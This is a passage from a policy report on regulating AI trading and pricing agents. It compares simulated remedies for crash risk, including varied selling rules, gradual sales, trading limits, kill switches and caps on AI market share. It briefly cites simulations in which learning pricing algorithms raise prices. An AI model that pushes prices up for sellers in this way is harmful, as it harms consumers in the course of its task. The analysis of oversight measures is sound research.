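Varied selling rules and slower sales both reduced tail losses in Kohli's main simulations, but they work against different types of rule. Kohli tested the two measures separately, in markets where agents managed 10% of capital and all followed the same type of rule.

| Change in tail loss | All agents sell when volatility rises | All agents sell after a large loss |
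|---|---|---|
| Varied settings | −65% | −8% |
| Sales spread over five days | −19% | −34% |

The 8% reduction is too small to distinguish from zero. When volatility rises, every agent sees nearly the same signal, so varied settings keep them from all responding at once. Rules based on losses already take effect at different times, because clients hold different portfolios. But these rules sell half of a client's holdings, and spreading that sale over time moves the price less.

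An authority that required only one of the two changes could therefore choose the wrong one. To avoid this, it would have to either find out which rules the agents follow or require both changes. Brokers may also find varied settings awkward, since two similar clients would get different protection and the one who sold last might complain.

A limit on the agents' combined trading works against both types of rule, but a tight limit often interferes with ordinary trading. The strictest limit Kohli tested lowered tail losses by 59% and took effect on 54% of days. A looser one lowered them by 35% and took effect on 15% of days. When agents also varied their settings and sold gradually, the looser limit took effect on only 0.7% of days.

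Together, the three measures lowered tail losses by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions about the market and the agents. Their effect on clients is less certain. Estimates for the alternative markets range from a loss of about 1% a year to a gain of almost 3%, and none is distinguishable from zero.

Trading pauses are a last resort because they act only after prices have moved. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the pause used on American exchanges never started after the false report, but freezing the agents' orders prevented the crash. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall said in a 2024 speech that each firm's trading algorithms need both built-in stop limits and human oversight with a kill switch. Breeden's suggestion of a market-wide switch goes beyond controls inside each firm, because no single firm can see when everyone's agents are selling at once.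 But stopping agents also stops those that would have bought, and traders who expect a pause may hurry to sell before it begins.

The main reason to want more model providers is the risk that one of them fails or receives false information. Kohli also recommends model diversity to reduce crowding in individual stocks, but the benefit in his own results is small. Among agents with strong opinions, moving to ten equal providers reduced crowding by about 5%, give or take 3 percentage points. Tailoring opinions more closely to each client reduced crowding by 15% but raised market-wide losses by 17%.

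### Acting on a fixed share

The evidence does not support any particular limit on AI participation, such as "no more than 30% AI". A limit of one algorithm per market might have kept prices low in Werner's three-seller markets, but a single learner was enough to raise prices in Xu's simulations. In Kohli's formula, the critical share of capital can double depending on whether people buy or sell as prices fall.

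Firms could also comply with a limit on AI share without reducing the risk. A limit on the number of AI participants would still let a few large funds run most of the order flow. A limit on AI order flow would hardly count agents that rarely trade until the day they all sold. Firms could replace learning software with fixed rules, which would lower the AI share even if the rules caused everyone to sell at the same moment, as portfolio insurance did in 1987.

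Even if a limit on the share of AI participants works as intended, it would keep out agents that correct prices or help landlords fill empty apartments, along with those that cause harm. Firms might also treat any share below the limit as safe.

### Acting before a critical share is known

Waiting for clear evidence also has risks. Prices may fall or stay flat at first, so an authority could see reassuring results until adoption was nearly complete. If other sellers or traders have adapted to the software by then, removing it may not restore the old prices.

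An authority that delays monitoring can also miss evidence it can't collect later. Harrington's test compares places or periods with different levels of adoption, so once every seller uses the software, the only comparison left is with old records. An authority that wants those records has to start collecting them while some sellers still set prices by hand. It also has to record agents' orders before a crash, because nobody can estimate how the agents normally respond to falling prices using only data from the crash's first day.

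Some remedies don't depend on knowing the critical share. Gradual selling reduces a fund's effect on prices whether agents manage 2% or 20% of the market, and it lowered clients' trading costs in Kohli's simulations. A freeze on agents' orders can be based on what the agents are doing that minute. These measures are also easier to introduce while few products depend on instant selling.

A rule adopted early can still do harm. In Kohli's market, making agents add random noise to their opinions increased tail losses and cost clients money, although such a rule would have seemed sensible after the minority game. An authority could limit this risk by first requiring brokers and software suppliers to report the data, then trying selling rules on some platforms and comparing those platforms with the rest. Such a trial could measure how the rules change agents' orders on ordinary days, but only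 a real sell-off would show how much they reduce a crash.
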